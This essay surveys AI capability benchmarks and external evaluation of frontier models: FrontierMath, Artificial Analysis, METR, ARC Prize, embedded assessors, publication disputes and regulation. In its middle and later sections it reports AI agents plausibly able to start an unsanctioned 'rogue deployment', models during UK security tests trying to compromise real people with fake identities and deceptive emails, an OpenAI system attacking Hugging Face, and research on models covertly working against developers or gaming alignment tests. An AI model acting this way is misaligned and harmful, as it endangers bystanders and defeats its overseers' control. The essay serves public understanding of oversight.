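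The next two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the index but not on tasks from Epoch's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Astra averaged 65% on those tasks, 17 points below Fable. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

The October round had only 11 tasks. If each task counts equally, failing one completely lowers a model's score by nine points, so a different choice of tasks could easily have changed the gap. The result shows that an employer choosing between two models with the same index score should try both on its own work, but it doesn't show that the index is wrong about the benchmarks it covers.

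### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians and keeps mostly private. Epoch introduced it in November 2024. Most people didn't learn that OpenAI had paid for it until that December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known either. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier.

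In January 2025 Epoch gave a fuller account. It said OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, had access to them and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. If a model did much worse on these 50 than on the others, that would suggest it had learned the answers to the others.

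This check can detect only a large effect. For a model that solves about half the problems, the gap between its scores on the 50 held-back problems and the 250 others would have to reach roughly 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Epoch also runs the test itself, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's own scores.

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after introducing it.

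It is awkward that the sponsor's own model saturated the benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra also solved seven of First Proof's ten unpublished problems in October, so leaked answers probably don't explain most of its mathematical ability. Epoch's newer FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions that mathematicians have not solved, so no sponsor can obtain the answers in advance.

### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell five places

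In October 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but about a week later it ranked ninth. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4 of the index with version 5. Artificial Analysis put the gap between the best proprietary and open-weight models at 12 points instead of three, apparently counting Kimi as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

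Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in the new version and their weights. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the total. Tests marked as private, meaning developers can't see the questions or can't see the answers, make up 60%.

Kimi may have fallen because Moonshot had tuned it to public tests, deliberately or not. It had ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of computer use that now counts for only 10% of the index. The physicist Stephen Hsu suggested another reason, that Chinese laboratories had given mathematics and science little priority. Science makes up a quarter of the index, so a model that falls 20 points behind in science loses five points overall.

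We can't tell from the change in rank which explanation is right, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions, their subjects and their secrecy at the same time. The component scores could help, since most of the science weight belongs to Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public. If Kimi did badly there too, Hsu's explanation would be more plausible, but if it did badly mainly on the private tests, tuning would be the more likely cause. The 2019 retest of ImageNet models was a clearer comparison, because researchers used the original procedure to gather a second set of existing photographs and kept the task the same.

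Artificial Analysis had already made some of the changes in earlier versions, including a switch to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a private test of office automation (Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 announcement). Frequent revisions keep the index useful, but they make old and new scores hard to compare. To tell whether Kimi improved on its predecessor, a reader needs scores for both on the same version of the index.

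The company is private and sells premium subscriptions to its research. It also works with developers, and in November 2026 it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark for office tasks involving images (Artificial Analysis, 2026), about two weeks after ranking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. The new benchmark isn't part of the index, and there's no sign that the partnership affected the ranking. But a firm that depends on early access to models has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

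Gemini 4 Carbon's release shows why early access is valuable to both developers and evaluators. Google let Artificial Analysis test the model before release, and mentioned its first-place ranking in the second sentence of the announcement. If the model had come fifth, Google could have left the ranking out.

### METR measures difficulty in human hours

Epoch infers a test's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR pays skilled people to do its tasks and measures difficulty by how long they take. METR then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

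METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, followed by checks for cheating. The work usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR trusts the result. It doesn't have the staff to test every model, so a model may be missing from its chart only for that reason. In spring 2026, METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

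The approach works best while some tasks are still too hard for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where she works, had few tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

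METR's estimates also depend on its choice of tasks. When it enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026).

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, tasks four times as long as today's best model can handle would stay hard for only about seven months. Each would take a person 108 hours, nearly three working weeks, and METR has to time several people on a task to know how difficult it is.

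Work that needs judgement is harder to score, however long the task. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Because these results depend on expert opinion, METR can't produce them as cheaply or repeat them as easily as the results of an automatic test.

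METR's trend seems more reliable than its individual time-horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well.

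Others extrapolate further from these numbers than METR does. Ho and colleagues found that index scores predicted time horizons fairly well, and some forecasters now convert the scores into horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

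Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the companies' figures are self-reported and cover messier work. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, with well-defined goals and little need for background knowledge.

### ARC Prize and the data-retention dispute

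ARC Prize depends on secrecy more than the others do, because it tests how models handle puzzles they have never seen. In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions.

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its hidden puzzles to the developer's servers. It requires every developer to agree not to keep the data, but some leakage is still possible, so it calls these puzzles "semi-private" (ARC Prize). To run its private tasks on open-weight models, METR needs a similar guarantee from the companies that host the models.

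In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 under new terms that required the company to retain customers' data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its hidden test under those terms, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The terms were general and Anthropic had not refused to be tested, but ARC Prize judged that the score wasn't worth exposing its questions.

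The gap in coverage of Anthropic's models was short. On 24 July ARC Prize published hidden-test results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, including a record 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)). The Decoder ranked Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 on the same benchmark, so Fable 5 seems to have had a score by then. It is less clear whether that score came from the hidden puzzles, or what Anthropic and ARC Prize had agreed about retention.

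Keeping a test's puzzles private doesn't hide their format. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the real ones. On Witness, another person's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its ARC-AGI-3 record may therefore partly reflect training on similar games.

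OpenAI argued instead that ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with unhelpful settings, and reported that the model beat Opus 5 with two settings changed. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer could use, but acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different ones (The Decoder). ARC Prize now allows two labelled results, one from a minimal common setup and one using the developer's own tools for managing long tasks.

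ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, but it publishes the donors' names and doesn't let them delay results. Its other rules do more to limit which models it verifies. It normally accepts commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, partly because it expects such companies to be under pressure to build generally useful models. It also spends at most $10,000 on a run and doesn't average several runs. An excellent model from a small company may therefore be missing from the verified list.

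### Models outside the charts

All four organisations can test a model once the public can use it, but the strongest models may not be public. METR publishes time horizons only for public models. ARC Prize sometimes tests models before release and publishes the results within 30 days of the release. If a model is never released, neither policy guarantees that outsiders will see a result.

This became more important in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, which implies that it expected to use such models internally while the public couldn't.

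During a pause like this, the public charts could level off while private models keep improving. If horizons continued to double every 3.6 months inside a company, a model six months ahead of the best public one would have a horizon about three times as long. The six-month lead is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead their private models are. Such gaps are rarely visible, but at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad two unreleased models did far better than the public models that outsiders tried.

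A levelling chart would look the same if private models had stopped improving too, so readers could also easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that they were still improving. Trackers could mark when a developer has stopped releasing models, so that readers don't mistake missing data for a slowdown.

Developers sometimes let outsiders examine unreleased models and internal research. Epoch and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

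## Can evaluators admitted by the labs replace an open contest?

Evaluators admitted by the labs can only partly replace an open contest. They can examine unreleased models, which public trackers can't access on their own. But each company negotiates who comes in, what they see and how much they may publish, so the results are hard to compare across companies.

### Three ways in

Two government bodies test frontier models by agreement with their makers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency behind the face recognition tests, and the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, as Tech Policy Press points out, so it can't require a lab to submit a model.

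Private firms and non-profits also test models under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups used their own methods to test early versions of GPT-5 for risks such as hacking and deception. Some of these versions had safety measures removed or showed the model's written reasoning. Sometimes outsiders only review the company's own work. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models, it ran large experiments to see how dangerous a criminal could make them. It asked outsiders to criticise the method because few of them could have run the experiments themselves.

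Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the aim is to give them access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe a model during training and talk to the people building it.

| | Who chooses the task | Do rivals face the same test? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Organiser | Yes | Organiser |
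| Government institute | Institute, within its agreements | Sometimes | Institute, within its agreements |
| Contracted firm | Firm, within an agreed area | Sometimes | Firm, often after the developer's approval |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, within an agreed scope | Not so far | Evaluators, after the developer's redactions |

A developer can refuse all four. Anyone can see from a contest's results which developers are missing, but there may be no public record that a developer declined a private test.

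### Four companies in one risk report

METR has come closest to a shared examination of unreleased models. In the first half of 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), it had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies used those models internally. It could also read the models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering.

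In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. It considered what the agents were able to do, why they might try to cause harm, and whether the company's controls would stop them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

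No open contest could have established this, because the answer depended on how each company used and monitored its own models. But the report resembled a contest in an important way, because one evaluator put the same question to four rivals.

But METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence was published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. If one company approves the release of unfavourable figures and another doesn't, the more open company looks worse. Contest organisers avoid this by publishing the same numbers for everybody. The four participants also didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, so the report left out several strong laboratories.

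### Anthropic and the British institute

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. Anthropic seems to have given no public reason. Some people in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models.

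The institute had published uncomfortable findings about Anthropic a month earlier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the institute documented 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people or organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Its researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the counts are a poor measure of which model is more dangerous.

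Only the timing links Anthropic's refusal to the August findings, although such a link would fit the pattern among American health plans, where those with low scores were more likely to stop publishing them. Other facts suggest the two were unrelated. On the day of Semafor's story, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, evidently METR. Anthropic's December letter to a British parliamentary committee (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) still described its work with the AI Security Institute as important and continuing.

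So Anthropic was choosing among examiners, and its refusal of the British institute doesn't show that it wanted to avoid examination. But letting companies choose their examiners makes the companies harder to compare. If Anthropic goes to METR and a rival goes to the British institute, nobody has results for both companies from the same test.

Equal treatment is even harder to check in the United States. DARPA's contractors in 1993 could read the rules and argue about them, but the Trump administration told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews. Semafor reports concern that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for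 its release.

### Who pays Anthropic's evaluators

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Faculty will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic said it made the choice because Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

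Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded the first problem in its announcement, writing that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or a government but that neither source exists yet. This is a fair defence of a temporary arrangement, but the plan covers five years, which is long for one.

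A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company looks for expertise and independence in an evaluator. Independence rules out owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would be a small fraction of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so the parent company would hardly depend on it. Faculty is much smaller and might. The operational test is harder to pass, because a consultancy whose programmers rely on Claude Code has its own reasons to want Anthropic's products to look safe.

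DeepMind's gift to CASP created a similar conflict, but CASP publishes every prediction, so a sceptic can recompute the scores. Evaluators inside an AI company will base much of their work on material that nobody else can see, so readers have to rely more on the evaluators' independence.

METR doesn't take money from frontier laboratories, but it has personal ties to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It reports that a lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked in the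 laboratories are well placed to test their models. That is true, but it is also a good reason to publish the connections.

Several groups have proposed rules for evaluators admitted by the labs. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The AI Evaluator Forum's published standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

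A contest would need repeatability more than rules on money and conflicts of interest. Those rules make one evaluator's report on one company more believable, but they don't ensure that two companies get the same test.

### OpenAI lets assessors into training

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named four organisations for a first phase, which covers models in training and in use inside the company.

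- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It can sample saved versions of the model from different points in the run.
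- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Evaluators who test a model during training can answer questions that they couldn't answer by testing only the finished model. If a model learns to hide bad behaviour halfway through training, its earlier versions may still show that behaviour openly. An outsider who gets only the final version might never discover it.

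Critics objected that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

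OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right that the programme falls short of what was promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sensibly concludes that the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, but that the programme doesn't do what Altman said it would. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

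Even with full access, this programme would not produce a common measure, because the four groups are asking different questions about one company. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part. It can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people with access to secret models, but entrants in CASP and WMT don't vet their judges.

### The argument over publication

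OpenAI's contracts with assessors in 2025 gave it a veto over what they published. According to excerpts OpenAI released, assessors had to submit their work for written approval before publication, and the outputs of unreleased models were classed as confidential. OpenAI said it checked the work for accuracy as well as for secrets. It offered to pay all its assessors, some of whom declined, and said that no payment depended on the result.

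In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. On 13 October Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. The companies feared that reviewers working inside them would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source added that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and both companies' replies.

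Anthropic answered that the description did not fit all its work. It said that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves a right to check and approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts.

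The sources were anonymous, but in these replies the companies concede much of what they said. Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's report is close to what OpenAI required in its 2025 contracts. That right presumably applies to evaluators new to Anthropic, such as Faculty.

The later agreements with established evaluators are better. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the deal.

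Transluce accepted a tighter limit. It can test at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can't publish any results about such models. Its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Those findings may well improve OpenAI's decisions, but they won't help outsiders who want to know how far private models are ahead of public ones.

### METR's redacted report

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows how such terms work in practice. Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices, using Anthropic's equipment. In November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to the research.

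Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but in a narrow sense Amodei kept his promise about the main findings. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see that evidence.

METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but argues that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would probably not have published that argument.

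On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, the company refused to show the committee the full report or the missing information. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

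Microsoft's 2018 translation claim was easier to check than METR's findings because Microsoft released the translations. METR's readers have no comparable material, so they can only decide how much to trust METR.

### What the law requires

Laws could make some of this compulsory, but the main ones mostly ask for disclosure.

| | Position in December 2026 | Must outsiders test the model? | What the public sees |
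|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code, backed by binding duties in the AI Act | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to deal with serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | The developer's safety framework, and how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Disclosures modelled largely on California's |

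The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Signatories send the detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way.

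Europe comes closest to requiring outside tests, but it leaves each developer to appoint its own evaluators, so two companies can comply without taking any of the same tests.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law also covers unreleased models to some extent, because large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

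At the federal level, testing remains voluntary. Companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of honouring the accord. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good, "but it's only based on their goodwill".

### When secrecy is justified

Companies have serious reasons to limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic argues that some information about its models would help malicious actors, and that other information, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains them, is commercially sensitive. It also redacted METR's report partly for safety reasons. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds up research could increase the danger by helping every other developer go faster.

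Dangerous findings are another good reason for delay. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the company fixes the fault. The British tests also affected people who had not agreed to take part, since the models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute and GitHub needed to remove what the models had left behind and warn the users involved.

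These reasons apply much more strongly to evidence about how a company works than to a score. NIST runs secret face recognition software on secret photographs and publishes the error rates without releasing the code or the images. CASP scored AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind had released its code. A result such as "solved 14 of 40 hidden tasks" reveals very little about how the developer trained the model. The trade-secret argument may justify many of Anthropic's redactions, but it would be a weak excuse for refusing to publish a common capability score.

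Rivals might learn from even a score that a level of ability they had thought distant is already possible, and criminals might learn which model is best at designing weapons. An evaluator could address the first concern by waiting a few months before publishing, and the second by leaving the most dangerous subjects out of the public results.

A stronger objection to a contest is that nobody yet knows how to score some of the risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, concludes that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

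Her argument supports publishing more evidence, but it also shows why an open contest can't yet replace embedded evaluators for this kind of risk. Speech recognition had a crude measure that everyone could compute, whereas Apollo and METR are still working out what to look for and need access to training records and staff to do it. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state exactly what claim each test was meant to examine, which would at least help readers avoid comparing results that mean different things.

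Capabilities are much easier to compare. METR has timed tasks and has already tested internal models at four rival companies for one report. It could run the same hidden tasks on each company's best model in the same month, publish all the scores after an agreed delay, and name any company that declined. The companies would not have to reveal how they trained their models. METR would need new tasks for each round, since the companies would have received the old ones.

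One idea in the Reuters report would make this harder. To protect trade secrets, companies had discussed banning reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. That might be sensible for people who read source code or training plans, but if the ban covered whole organisations, METR could no longer examine Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. Competitors in MLPerf check each other's results by inspecting code and logs, but these are among the things frontier developers most want to keep from their rivals. An outside evaluator with the same access to every company is a more realistic option, if the companies will let it use the same test for all of them.
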